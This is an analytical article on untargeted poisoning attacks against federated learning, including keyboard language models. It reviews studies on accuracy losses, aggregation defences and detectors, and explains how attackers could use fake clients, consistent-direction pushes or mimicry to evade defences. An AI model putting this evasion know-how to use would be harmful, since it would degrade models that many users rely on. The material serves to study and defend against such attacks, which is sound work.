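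Even a perfect estimate of the Bayes error would give only an upper limit on accuracy, and honest federated training normally falls short of it because the data is limited and the model is imperfect. A provider that scored 80 percent on a task with a limit of 95 percent would still have to work out how much of the 15-point gap was normal.

Poisoning creates a problem for extrapolation because the attack may already have lowered the results the provider extrapolates from. Suppose that after n rounds, honest training would reach an accuracy of 85 − 40/√n percent, and an attack from the first round lowers this to 80 − 40/√n. After 100 rounds, the model is at 76 percent instead of 81. A provider that fits the formula to its own results will correctly predict the poisoned run's plateau of 80 percent. To predict 85, it would need curves from runs it already knew were honest. The LCBench and chest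 X-ray curves come from ordinary training, so good predictions on them do not show that the methods would predict the honest plateau from a poisoned run.

### Attacks that begin midway

If an attack starts late, the provider can compare accuracy with earlier rounds of the same run. Suppose accuracy has settled at 85 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 point from round to round, and then falls. If the provider averages 20 rounds before the change and 20 after it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(1/20 + 1/20), or 0.32 points. By the same reasoning as before, the provider would detect a fall of 0.9 points four times out of five.

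In practice the fall would have to be larger. Each round starts from the previous round's model, so successive scores tend to move together and 20 rounds carry less information than 20 independent measurements. The provider also doesn't know which rounds to check. If it checked after every one of 3,000 rounds at the 5 percent level, it could expect about 150 false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent, it would have to raise the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 4.3, and the smallest detectable fall would grow from 0.9 to 1.6 points. The provider would still detect a sudden loss of 5 points.

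A break in the curve shows only that something changed. The cause might be an attack, a holiday that alters what people type, a software update on many phones or a different mix of countries among the clients. Testing a saved earlier model on the new data can help tell a worse model from harder data. An attack present from the first round leaves no such break.

Such an attack might still make accuracy less steady, because random selection includes more of the attacker's clients in some rounds than in others. Chen and colleagues advise providers to monitor this instability as well as accuracy. In the earlier four-round example, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.6 points in the attacked run and 0.5 in the clean one. But heterogeneity also makes accuracy vary, so a provider would need to know how much variation is normal for its own clients before it could call 1.6 suspicious. And if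 an attack lowered every score by the same 5 points, the standard deviation would stay at 0.5.

This advice comes from experiments on backdoors. On the Purchase shopping records, one backdoor attack often succeeded at a particular share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same share, which would have made the attack hard to hide. Chen and colleagues also built untargeted attacks into their test software but left the incomplete results out of the paper, so they give no figure for how often instability would reveal an untargeted attack that lowers accuracy by a few points.

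## How much accuracy do untargeted attacks cost?

In published experiments, untargeted attacks have removed anywhere from none to almost all of a model's accuracy. Much of this variation comes from the share of clients the attacker controls, which researchers have set at anywhere from one in 10,000 to about one in five. Only some of the losses are small enough for a provider to overlook.

### Attacks by very few clients

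Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attackers as strong as they consider realistic for phones. One kind of attacker feeds false data to 0.1 percent of the clients. The other takes over the software of 0.01 percent and can send any update. They simulated 1,000 clients for CIFAR10, 5,000 for Purchase and 34,000 for FEMNIST, and selected 25 or 50 clients per round. They report these accuracies for plain averaging in their introduction.

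| Dataset | No attack | False data on 0.1% of clients | False updates from 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

False data therefore lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 2 points, and false updates by 3.7 to 10. But the results section of the same paper gives different figures for FEMNIST. There, false data lowered accuracy by about 5 points and false updates by only about 2, which makes false data the more damaging attack. The version that Shejwalkar and colleagues prepared for the 2022 IEEE symposium still contains both sets of figures. They use FEMNIST to argue that providers will overlook a loss in accuracy, but the paper leaves it unclear whether false updates lowered accuracy on that dataset by 2 points or 10.

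The share of malicious clients is also puzzling. On CIFAR10, 0.01 percent of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client. The same share is half a client on Purchase and 3.4 clients on FEMNIST, so the attacker could control a whole client only on FEMNIST. The appendix doesn't explain this. Perhaps the simulation gave every selected client a 0.01 percent chance of being malicious. A CIFAR10 run selects 25 clients in each of 1,000 rounds, so it would include 2.5 malicious updates on average, and the first would typically arrive after about 400 rounds.

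If so, the 82.9 percent may be the accuracy the model had reached just before the first malicious update destroyed it, rather than the accuracy of a slightly damaged model. Against plain averaging, the attack makes its false updates enormous, and Shejwalkar and colleagues write that a single one is enough to ruin the model and stop it learning. The accuracy they report is also the highest from any round of the run. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with their statement that the final model converges with high accuracy, and the published figures don't show which is right. A provider that tested its model after every round would almost certainly notice such a collapse. It could return to the last good version, and would then be 3.7 points short of the accuracy it might have reached.

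The figures for false data are better evidence of a loss that could stay hidden, because wrong labels cannot produce updates of arbitrary size. But the test favoured the attacker. On CIFAR10, each malicious client trained on 50,000 wrongly labelled examples, a thousand times as many as the average honest client. A phone could not process that much in one round. When Shejwalkar and colleagues capped the malicious clients at 100 times the average, the losses were negligible under robust aggregation rules but still depended on the dataset under plain averaging.

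Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the small losses to random selection, because most rounds in their simulations include no malicious client. That protection weakens as rounds get larger. If 0.01 percent of the 35.5 million phones available in the Japanese Gboard example were malicious, the attacker would control 3,550. With 6,500 phones in each round, an average of 0.65 would be malicious, and about 48 percent of rounds would include at least one. Over 3,000 rounds, the attacker would send nearly 2,000 updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that selecting more clients per round makes false updates more damaging under plain averaging. Their result for 25 clients per round therefore gives little reassurance to a provider that averages thousands of updates without limiting their size.

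### How much simple defences help

Limiting the size of each update takes little computation and greatly reduces an attack's effect. In norm bounding, the server measures the length of each update (the square root of the sum of its squared values) and shrinks any update longer than a threshold τ to that length. If 25 clients have equal weight and one is malicious, replacing its honest update with a false one can move the average by at most 2τ/25, or 8 percent of the threshold. With 6,500 clients, the maximum is 0.03 percent.

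Shejwalkar and colleagues compared norm bounding with two rules that need more computation. Trimmed averaging sorts the clients' values for each parameter, drops the largest and smallest few, and averages the rest. Multi-Krum keeps whole updates that are close to other updates and discards those that are far away. With the realistic shares of malicious clients, no attack reduced accuracy by more than 1 percentage point on any of the three datasets under any of the three rules. Even with 1 percent of clients malicious, accuracy fell by less than 1 point in most settings.

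They also tested an attack over 5,000 rounds, with 0.1 percent of clients sending false updates. Trimmed averaging and Multi-Krum withstood it completely, and accuracy even rose. Under norm bounding, accuracy fell by less than 5 points. A fall of nearly 5 points would match the loss in the FEMNIST example. Norm bounding needs the least computation of the three defences and is the one they recommend for production, but this test had ten times as many compromised devices as they consider realistic.

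When 10 percent of clients were malicious, attacks seriously reduced accuracy under all three rules on at least some datasets. On FEMNIST, trimmed averaging lost more accuracy than norm bounding, although the theoretical guarantee for trimmed averaging covers up to 25 percent malicious clients.

### When one client in five is malicious

Most research on these attacks assumes a far larger share of malicious clients. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) used 20 percent because earlier studies had. Its experiments trained models with 100 clients, or 300 for FEMNIST, and usually let the attacker see every honest update before sending its own.

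With trimmed averaging as the defence, the drop in accuracy depended heavily on the task. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that simple models classify almost perfectly, accuracy fell by less than 1 point, though according to another passage it fell from 98 to 96 percent. On CIFAR10 it fell by as much as 50 points, so a researcher who tested the defence only on MNIST would conclude that it works.

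Khan and colleagues found that attacks reduced accuracy more when the clients' data differed more. They divided Fashion-MNIST among the clients fairly evenly in one case and very unevenly in another. Without an attack, accuracy was 88 percent with the even division and 86 percent with the uneven one. Under attack, it fell to 80 percent and 59 percent, losses of 8 and 27 points. A second attack, which adapts to the data in each round, reduced accuracy in the uneven case to 51 percent. When honest clients' updates differ more, a false update can lie further from their average without standing out. A provider with varied clients therefore has more accuracy to lose, and also has the least idea of what accuracy to expect.

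The number of training rounds also affects how much accuracy an attack removes. In the experiment that introduced FedRecover, a recovery method, an MNIST model trained for 2,000 rounds, with each client taking one small step per round, and the attack lowered its accuracy from 96 to 81 percent. Khan and colleagues let each client take many steps per round and finished training in 50 rounds. The same attack then lowered accuracy by about 2 points, because the attacker had fewer chances to interfere.

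Khan and colleagues' largest experiment gave the opposite result from CIFAR10. They trained a language model on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Each of about 300,000 users was a client, and the server selected 50 per round and used plain averaging. The attack did substantial damage when 20 percent of users, about 60,000 people, were malicious. It had no effect below a few percent, though the paper gives the threshold as 5 percent in one sentence and 2 percent in another.

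This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Plain averaging puts no limit on one client's influence, so the absence of any damage must partly reflect how the attack worked. The attack was originally designed to evade robust rules, and its updates may have been much smaller than plain averaging would have allowed. The server also applied the average through Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each step to the size of recent ones, which may have reduced the damage. On the three datasets in *Back to the Drawing Board*, enormous updates did harm even at a nominal 0.01 percent.

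### A benchmark of many attacks

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison, which tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It used two training methods and split the data both evenly and unevenly among clients. All clients took part in every round, as hospitals or banks would. Eight of the attacks falsify updates, and the table shows the average accuracy loss from five of these across the defences and settings.

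| What the malicious clients send | Loss on MNIST (points) | Loss on CIFAR-10 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 28.6 | 20.9 |
| Their own updates, reversed | 37.2 | 17.0 |
| The honest average with a small shift | 37.5 | 1.1 |
| The most distant update that still lies within the honest spread | 34.8 | 5.5 |
| A copy of one honest client's update | 1.4 | 5.7 |

How well MNIST resists attack depends on the experiment. Khan and colleagues found it almost immune, but it was the more fragile dataset in this benchmark. Even trimmed averaging, the rule they tested, reached a mean accuracy of only 59.1 percent on MNIST under the benchmark's attacks, slightly below plain averaging at 62.4 percent. The benchmark includes slower training and cruder attacks, which may explain some of the difference.

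Norm bounding did better than plain averaging but did not bring the loss below 1 point. Under attack, its accuracy averaged 77.9 percent on MNIST and 65.4 percent on CIFAR-10, about 17 and 6 points below the averages across all defences without an attack (95.1 and 71.2 percent). The comparison is rough because norm bounding's own accuracy without an attack may differ from those averages, but it still shows how much the reassuring results for phones depend on malicious clients being rare.

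Three of the CIFAR-10 losses in the table are under 6 points, small enough to be mistaken for the effect of a hard task. But these are averages, so a mean loss of 5.5 points could come from defences that each lost about that much, or from one defence in ten that lost 55 while the others lost nothing. Some of the averages do hide large differences. With the slower training method on MNIST, the attack in the fourth row reduced accuracy by 9.7 points when the clients had similar data and by 66.1 when they did not.

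### Attacks through fake clients

The attackers in these experiments mostly need to break into real devices. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, argue that attackers could use fake clients instead. Software called an emulator lets a laptop imitate a phone, so one person might register many clients without buying or hacking any device. These clients have no genuine data and, like all clients, receive only the shared model, so they cannot see what honest clients send.

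Xie and colleagues first looked at why earlier attacks often fail against defences, and found that the false updates changed direction between rounds and so cancelled each other out. They tested two of these attacks on MNIST under trimmed averaging, with 20 fake clients for every 100 real ones. In one attack, more than 35 percent of the parameters reversed direction in every round. In the other, about 10 percent did for most of the first 1,000 rounds, when the model's error was high. That figure later rose above 40 percent, and the model recovered.

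The PoisonedFL attack keeps pushing the model in one random direction throughout training, so the small effects that survive the defence add up. It also weakens its updates when earlier ones seem to have been filtered out. Across five datasets, it defeated eight defences, including norm bounding, trimmed averaging and Multi-Krum, and in many cases left the model no better than random guessing. Xie and colleagues, who designed the attack, conclude that federated learning is considerably less robust than researchers had thought.

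The result makes a failed attack less reassuring. If the attack failed because its effects cancelled out, the defence did little to stop it, and a better attack may succeed against the same defence. Yet damage is easiest to notice when the model guesses at random. Xie and colleagues expect the provider to abandon such a model, which makes PoisonedFL a way to shut a service down. They do not show that it can lower accuracy by 5 percentage points and no further.

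### Which attackers are realistic?

The two sides disagree mainly about how many clients an attacker could control. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a quarter of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be 250 million phones, which would cost more than $6 billion at their price of $25 each. They add that anyone who could control that many, such as an insider at the company that makes the app, could probably control the server too and would not need to poison anything from outside.

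At the same price, the 3,550 phones controlled by the paper's own realistic attacker in the Japanese example would cost about $89,000. Breaking into them, getting past Android's checks for tampered devices and paying the engineering team mentioned earlier would make the full cost much higher. A company or a government could still afford it, so the argument that such an attack is unlikely depends more on motive than on price.

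Fake clients would make an attack much cheaper, because an emulated phone costs almost nothing. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already keep them out. They argue that if an attacker could run millions of fake accounts, the provider should fix that before deploying federated learning. They cite a news report that Facebook shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019, which shows both that a large company can catch fakes in bulk and that people keep making them. Xie and colleagues cite tools for creating fake devices but ran their attack in simulation. Neither paper tests whether an emulated phone could pass a real service's security checks.

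Chen and colleagues take a middle position. They consider it practical to compromise 1 to 10 percent of clients, at least ten times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow. They object more to the assumption that malicious clients take part whenever the attacker wants. In their example, the attacker wants a 99 percent chance of controlling at least four of the ten selected clients. They calculate that this requires compromising 71 of 100 clients, but they treat each pick as independent. Since a server would not pick the same client twice in a round, 69 would be enough.

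However, requiring four malicious clients in a single round is very strict, because an untargeted attack can do its damage gradually with fewer. An attacker with 10 of the 100 clients would have at least one selected in 67 percent of rounds, and four or more in about 0.8 percent. Chen and colleagues also calculate that an attack has only a 0.001 percent chance of lasting five rounds in a row when a tenth of the clients take part in each round, but that is the chance for one particular client. The attacker with ten clients would have at least one selected in each of the five rounds about 13 percent of the time.

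Their published results cover only backdoors, so they cannot show how much these constraints reduce the accuracy loss from an untargeted attack. The backdoors became less reliable under random selection and with varied clients, and controlling more clients did not always make them stronger.

In a network of ten hospitals or banks, two malicious clients already make up 20 percent, so experiments with that share are closer to such a network than to a keyboard app. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested false data among institutions, with the malicious users either spread across 50 organisations or concentrated in a few, and found no effect even with plain averaging. They did not test false updates in this setting because they consider such organisations too hard to take over. But even without a takeover, a serious software bug could make a hospital send updates as harmful as an attacker's.

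### Could an attacker aim for a small loss?

By the earlier calculation, a provider with five clean runs that vary by half a point would usually catch a loss of 1.5 points or more. False data lowered accuracy on CIFAR10 by 1.5 points, which is at that limit. Without clean runs, the provider could easily mistake a loss of 2 to 6 points for normal, but not the losses of 20 to 50 points in many of the experiments with more malicious clients.

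An attack that can remove 50 points of accuracy can presumably be weakened by using fewer clients, sending less extreme updates or taking part in fewer rounds. Several attacks already adjust their strength automatically, but the ones described here do so to get past a defence and then cause as much damage as they can. The experiments therefore show little about how precisely an attacker could cause a chosen loss of, say, 4 points.

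An attacker may not find it easy to control how much accuracy the model loses. In Zhang and colleagues' paper, the small-shift attack sets its strength by a formula, and it lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on one dataset and 37.5 on the other. The attacker also can't rehearse the training on the real clients' data, and random selection determines how many of its clients take part in each round.

Like the provider, the attacker cannot observe the accuracy the model would have reached without the attack. It receives the shared model whenever one of its clients is selected and can test that model on whatever data it holds. But if the model scores 80 percent, the attacker cannot tell whether the attack has removed 5 points or none. It can start cautiously and strengthen the attack until accuracy visibly drops, but the provider could notice the same drop. Attacking from the first round avoids the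 drop but leaves the attacker unsure whether the attack is working.

### What would a lack of known incidents mean?

All these losses come from simulations, so documented attacks on deployed systems would be valuable evidence. Their absence would be much weaker evidence, because an attack can appear in the public record only after the provider notices that accuracy is too low, works out that malicious clients are the cause, and decides to disclose it. A small loss from an untargeted attack is hard to notice, and a company has little to gain from disclosing it.

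Suppose providers notice one such attack in ten, correctly diagnose half of those, and disclose half of those they diagnose. Each attack then has a 2.5 percent chance of becoming public. If ten attacks had taken place, the chance that none became public would be 0.975¹⁰, or 78 percent. Someone who began with even odds between ten attacks and none would still put the chance of ten attacks at 44 percent after finding no reports.

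The lack of public reports is better evidence about attacks that wreck a model, such as PoisonedFL at full strength. Users would complain and engineers would investigate, so several such attacks on large services would probably have left some public trace. The lack of reports is very weak evidence about whether a keyboard model has been 4 points worse than it should be since its first day of training.

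## Can malicious updates be recognised without knowing the lost accuracy?

A provider that can see individual updates can look for suspicious ones and exclude the clients that sent them, even if it doesn't know how much those updates would have lowered accuracy. Some methods compare the updates within one round, and others compare each client's update with its earlier ones. Both can catch crude attacks. But they measure how unusual an update is, not how much harm it does, and an honest client with rare data can look more unusual than a careful attacker.

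### Krum and Multi-Krum

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) introduced Krum, an aggregation rule that favours updates with close neighbours. If n clients send updates and at most m of them are malicious, each update's score is the sum of its n − m − 2 smallest squared distances to the other updates. Krum uses only the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, for example the n − m lowest, so it discards fewer honest updates.

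The rule would fail if the server added up the distances to all the other updates. One malicious client could send an enormous update that dragged the average of all the updates far from the honest ones, and a second could send that average. The average has the smallest total squared distance to the whole set, so the server would select the second client's update.

In the following one-parameter example, two of seven clients are malicious, so each score is the sum of the three smallest squared distances (7 − 2 − 2 = 3).

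| Client | Update | Score if F and G send −10 | Score if F and G send 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| B (honest) | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| C (honest) | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| D (honest) | 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| E (honest) | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| F and G (malicious) | −10 or 0 | 206 each | 0.05 each |

When F and G send −10, their updates are close to each other but far from everyone else's, so their scores are hundreds of times higher than any honest client's. Multi-Krum keeps the five lowest-scoring updates, which are the five honest ones, and averages them to get 0.36. Plain averaging would give −2.6.

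When F and G send 0, Multi-Krum keeps both and discards D and E, who are honest. The average falls to 0.12, a third of the honest step. Plain averaging would have given 0.26, so using Multi-Krum against this milder attack is worse than using no defence.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust and also described a worse case of the same kind. In a version with ten clients, two honest clients send −1, six honest clients send 0, and two malicious clients send slightly less than +1. Multi-Krum discards the two updates at −1 and averages the other eight. The honest average is −0.25, but the result is almost +0.25, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

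The proof limits such errors, but the limit loosens as the honest updates vary more. With two malicious clients among ten, the squared error is at most about 4.4 times the variance of the honest updates. Krum's original guarantee also assumes that honest updates all come from the same distribution, as if every client drew its examples from one shared pool. With the same ten clients, it requires the typical distance between an honest update and the true update to be less than a sixth of the true update's length. Phones whose owners write in different dialects are unlikely to meet either condition.

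### Predicting a client's next update

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, look for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time. An honest client computes its updates from the same data in every round, so they should change in a predictable way as the model changes. A client that makes its updates up is likely to break the pattern. In each round, the server does the following:

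1. It predicts each client's update as the client's previous update plus H × (the latest change in the model). H describes how updates respond to changes in the model, and the server estimates a single H for all clients from the last ten rounds.
2. It measures the distance between each client's predicted and actual update and divides it by the total for all clients. The average of this figure over ten rounds is the client's suspicion score.
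3. It tests whether the scores fall into more than one cluster. If they do, it divides the clients into two clusters, removes the one with the higher average score and restarts the training.

Suppose honest updates to one parameter shrink from 0.30 to 0.26 as the model improves, so the correction in the first step is −0.04. For an honest client, the server correctly predicts 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26. A malicious client that reverses its updates sends −0.30 and then −0.26, but the server predicts −0.30 − 0.04 = −0.34, which is wrong by 0.08. Zhang, Cao and colleagues prove that clients that reverse every update have higher expected scores than honest ones, but the proof assumes that all clients' data come from the same distribution.

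In the FLDetector experiments, 28 percent of clients were malicious and every client took part in every round. On FEMNIST, with 300 writers as clients, FLDetector found every client behind an untargeted attack and made no false alarms under any of four aggregation rules. With the median as the aggregation rule, the attack had lowered accuracy from 64.4 to 14.3 percent, and retraining without the flagged clients raised it to 63.2 percent. But a provider would notice a 50-point loss even without a detector, so this result is weak evidence that FLDetector would find clients who lower accuracy by 5 points.

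Khan and colleagues got the opposite result on the same dataset. They made 20 percent of clients malicious and added a little noise to the clients' images or labels. FLDetector made no errors on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but on FEMNIST it flagged no clients, malicious or honest. They attribute this to the greater differences between FEMNIST's writers, which make a malicious update easier to hide.

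This can't be the whole explanation, because the original experiment also used real FEMNIST writers. The added noise, the smaller share of malicious clients or differences in the training may also have mattered. Khan and colleagues did not repeat the test without noise, so their results don't show which of these mattered. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also found FLDetector inaccurate in many cases and likewise attributed this to differences between clients' data.

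### Other ways to use a client's record

*Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation* (Al Mallah, López and colleagues, 2021) proposes checking whether each client is really training. The server tracks whether a client's model approaches the shared model over time and how sharply its updates change direction. It also tests whether the client's model improves on its own earlier results on a small dataset. The method assumes that attackers fabricate updates and push in a different direction each round. An attacker that always pushes in the same direction, as PoisonedFL does, might look more like a client that is making progress. A client that trains on wrong labels might also pass the check, because it really is training.

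Gupta, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*, keep two records of each client. The average of its last few updates smooths out chance variation, and the sum of all its updates shows the direction in which it has pushed the model. The server uses these records to separate attackers from honest clients with poor data, such as a cheap camera that takes blurred pictures of things no other client has photographed. It gives these honest clients less weight but doesn't exclude them. Accuracy fell by only about 1 percent when up to 47.5 percent of clients were malicious. However, the attackers used four standard methods and attacked in every round. The records would be less informative if an attacker sometimes behaved honestly.

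### Unusual updates and harmful updates

Without a training run free of malicious clients, the provider can't measure how much a client reduces accuracy, so detectors look at the distance, direction or consistency of updates instead. This works when an attacker sends −10 and everyone else sends something near 0.3, but it can also flag honest clients or miss malicious ones.

Honest clients with rare data can look suspicious. Client E in the Krum example might be the only phone whose owner writes in a particular dialect. Al Mallah and colleagues point out that federated learning is meant to benefit from such differences, so the server should accept even models with low accuracy that diverge from the shared one. If a detector excludes these clients, the model gets worse for people like their owners. The provider may not notice this loss either, because it has no training run that includes them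 to compare against.

False alarms can also greatly outnumber attackers. In the earlier example, where 1 phone in 10,000 was malicious, a round of 6,500 phones included 0.65 malicious ones on average. A detector that caught every malicious phone but wrongly flagged 1 percent of the honest ones would flag about 65 honest phones per round, or 100 for every malicious one.

Malicious updates can also look ordinary. Suppose honest clients' updates to one parameter have long-run averages from 0.1 to 0.5, depending on their data. A malicious client whose honest average would be 0.3 sends updates that average 0.2. No single update looks strange, but if a fifth of the clients do the same, the overall average is 0.02 too low in every round. Over 1,000 rounds, those errors add up to 20 if nothing corrects them. Random errors of the same size would typically add up to only about 0.6, because they partly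 cancel.

Honest clients correct some of the drift, because their updates pull harder as the model moves away from what suits their data. The model then tends to settle where the honest and malicious updates balance, rather than where honest training would have taken it. Zhao, Shi and colleagues likewise argue in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* that updates which a defence accepts in every round can still shift the model over many rounds.

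A longer record doesn't fully solve this problem. It would show that the malicious client's updates average 0.2, and not by chance. But some honest clients' updates also average 0.2 because of what their owners type, and the record doesn't include the reason for a client's average.

### Newer detectors, and attackers who know them

Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* that existing detectors often mistake honest clients for attackers. In their method, SafeFL, the server saves the shared models from the first rounds and generates artificial data on which training would follow a similar path. It then tests each client's model on those data, on the assumption that malicious models will do worse. One version clusters the clients by their results. The other accepts only clients whose loss is below the median, so it would flag about half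 of them even if nobody attacked.

SafeFL also depends on the early models being sound. To protect them, the server groups the updates in the early rounds and uses only the largest group, assuming that most clients are honest and send similar updates. Clients with rare data may therefore have little influence on the artificial data the server later uses to judge them.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, consider attackers who behave honestly in some rounds to gain trust. They point out that a detector which always divides clients into two groups will discard honest updates in a round without an attack. Their server must know that at least two clients are honest. It reduces every update to its position along the two directions in which the updates differ most, and uses the distance between two known clients' updates to decide how close together honest updates should be. It then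 generates artificial points around the edge of the honest group, so that honest clients just outside can join it. This may help slightly unusual clients, but one with very rare data could still be too far away unless the known clients include one like it.

An attacker who knows how a detector works can shape updates to pass it, so providers should want to know how it performs against such an attacker. Krum's theory covers this case by assuming that attackers know the rule and every honest update. Dou and colleagues tested SafeFL against eleven attacks, including one adapted to it, and report that it outperformed earlier detectors. EnCAgg's threat model assumes that attackers do not know how the server combines updates, so its results don't cover attackers who do.

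Two such tests of FLDetector gave conflicting results. Its designers found that it remained effective, but their published comparison used a backdoor attack on CIFAR10. Khan and colleagues designed an untargeted attack whose updates stay close to the server's predictions, and tried it in 32 combinations of dataset, training method and share of malicious clients. FLDetector missed at least some malicious clients in 30 of them.

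The errors were worst on MNIST, where the detector had been perfect against an ordinary attack. When clients took one training step per round, it missed 80 to 100 percent of the malicious clients and flagged 39 to 48 percent of the honest ones as malicious.

### Phones rarely have a record

FLDetector needs a client's previous update and averages its score over ten rounds. A hospital that takes part in every round can meet both requirements, but a phone usually can't. In the Japanese Gboard example, the average participating phone contributed only 2.3 times (3,000 × 6,500 / 8.5 million), often with many rounds in between. By a phone's second contribution, the model may have changed so much that the first update poorly predicts what an honest one should look like.

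The server may be unable to tell that two updates came from the same phone, since phones often have no lasting identifier. Khan and colleagues consider FLDetector incompatible with cross-device training because the server lacks consistent records. Krum and Multi-Krum need no history, because they compare only updates from the same round.

### Searching for attackers when only sums are visible

All these methods need the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides to protect privacy. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) proposes a compromise based on group testing, which can find a few infected people without testing everyone separately. A laboratory mixes samples from several people, and a negative result clears everyone in the mixture.

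FedGT puts clients into overlapping groups and runs secure aggregation within each group, so the server sees one sum per group. In the main experiments, 15 clients formed eight groups of four. If the group containing clients 1, 2, 3 and 4 passes the test and the group containing 4, 5, 6 and 7 fails, client 4 is probably honest, and clients 5, 6 and 7 become suspects. Results from the other groups help narrow down the suspects. Because tests can be wrong, the server uses all eight results to calculate how likely each client is to be malicious, then excludes the most suspicious ones.

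The clients give up some privacy for this. By combining the group sums, the server can calculate the total for as few as four clients, whereas ordinary secure aggregation would reveal only the total for all 15.

The server measures the accuracy of each group's combined model on 100 validation examples, then clusters the groups by their models' accuracy and parameters. It treats the cluster with the highest average accuracy as free of malicious clients. This again compares the clients with one another rather than with a clean run. If every group contained a malicious client, the server would still treat the groups with the best results as free of them.

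Xhemrishi and colleagues tested FedGT only on data poisoning, which they consider the most realistic threat among institutions. It mostly worked well when the clients had similar data. They also tested it on ISIC2019, a set of skin lesion images, which they divided among the clients by the imaging system that took them. In an untargeted attack by two of these clients, one version of FedGT produced a more accurate model than a server that knew the attackers and removed only those two. This happened because FedGT also removed honest clients whose unusual data were lowering overall accuracy.

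A second version of FedGT removed too many clients. When no client was malicious, it reached 60.7 percent accuracy, averaged over the types of lesion, compared with 63.3 percent for training without a defence. Each figure comes from a single run, and another run without a defence reached 63.8 percent, so chance may explain part of the difference.

The loss of accuracy was larger in a targeted attack, in which five clients labelled melanomas as harmless moles. This version of the defence cut the share of melanomas that the model mistook for moles from 39 to 18 percent, but it also lowered overall accuracy from 60.3 percent without a defence to 54.9 percent. Removing only the five malicious clients would have given 61.0 percent, so the false alarms lowered overall accuracy far more than the attack did.

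## Is there a limit that no detector can pass?

There is a limit if honest clients have different data and the server knows only what the clients send. A malicious client can then send the same update that an honest client with rare data would have sent, and no analysis of the updates can tell the two apart. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) makes this argument with a single "weird" update. The server should ignore the update if an attacker sent it, but value it if it came from an honest client with unusual data, because the other clients may have nothing like that data.

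### Ten clients and two explanations

Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter, x. Each client's loss, ½(x − a)², measures how badly the model fits its data, where a is the value of x that fits that data best. Eight clients report a = 0 and two report a = 5.

If the two are malicious, only the other eight matter, so the best x is 0 and the attainable loss is 0. If all ten are honest, the best x is the average of their values, which is 1, and the attainable loss is (8 × ½ × 1² + 2 × ½ × 4²) / 10 = 2. The reports are identical in both cases, so the server can't determine whether the attainable loss is 0 or 2, or which x to choose.

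| Server's choice of x | Loss above the best if two clients are malicious | Loss above the best if all ten are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Plain averaging gives x = 1 and the median gives x = 0, so each is exactly right under only one of the two explanations. Any x the server picks is at least 0.5 away from the best value under one of them, which makes the loss at least 0.125 too high there.

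The server cannot tell whether there was an attack by measuring the loss afterwards. If it picks 0.5, the ten reported losses average 2.125 in either case. If all ten clients are honest, that is 0.125 above the lowest average they could have reached. If two are malicious, the honest clients' real loss is 0.125, and the two false reports account for the rest of the average.

### The general lower bound

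Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this problem in general. Their theorem concerns f(x), the average loss of the honest clients, and its minimum f*. It also uses the gradient, the slope of a client's loss in each parameter, from which the client computes its update. The assumptions are:

- At most a share δ of the clients is malicious.
- Each honest client's loss is a smooth bowl whose curvature is at least μ and at most 1.
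- At every x, the squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average is at most ζ², averaged over the honest clients. This is the limit on heterogeneity.

For every algorithm, there is then some set of clients for which

expected f(output) − f* ≥ c × δζ²/μ,

where c is a positive constant. More rounds or more computation cannot push the error below this floor.

The proof generalises the ten-client example. Here μ = 1, a share δ of the clients report a = ζ/√δ, and the rest report 0. If the clients reporting a are malicious, the best x is 0. If they are honest, the best x is δ × ζ/√δ = ζ√δ. The algorithm receives the same input in both cases, so it gives the same output, which is at least ½ζ√δ away from one of the two best values. The extra loss in that case is at least ½ × (½ζ√δ)² = δζ²/8. With δ = 0.2 and ζ² = 5, the unusual clients report a = 5 and the extra loss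 is 0.125, as in the table.

For other values of μ, the same calculation gives δζ²/(8μ). The paper's appendix gives δζ²/(4μ), which is twice the value its own functions imply, but the theorem still holds because it doesn't specify the constant.

### Copying an honest client

The malicious clients in the proof imitate honest clients that might have existed, but they can also copy one that does exist. Karimireddy and colleagues call this the mimic attack: every malicious client sends the same update as one chosen honest client. It is the limiting case of a careful attack, because no property of the update itself separates it from an honest one. The attack does harm because repeating the update gives one client's data too much weight.

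The attack was tested on handwritten digits with 25 clients, five of them malicious. The honest clients had either similar data or very different data, in which case each client held only one or two of the ten digits.

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy under attack, similar data | Accuracy under attack, different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% |
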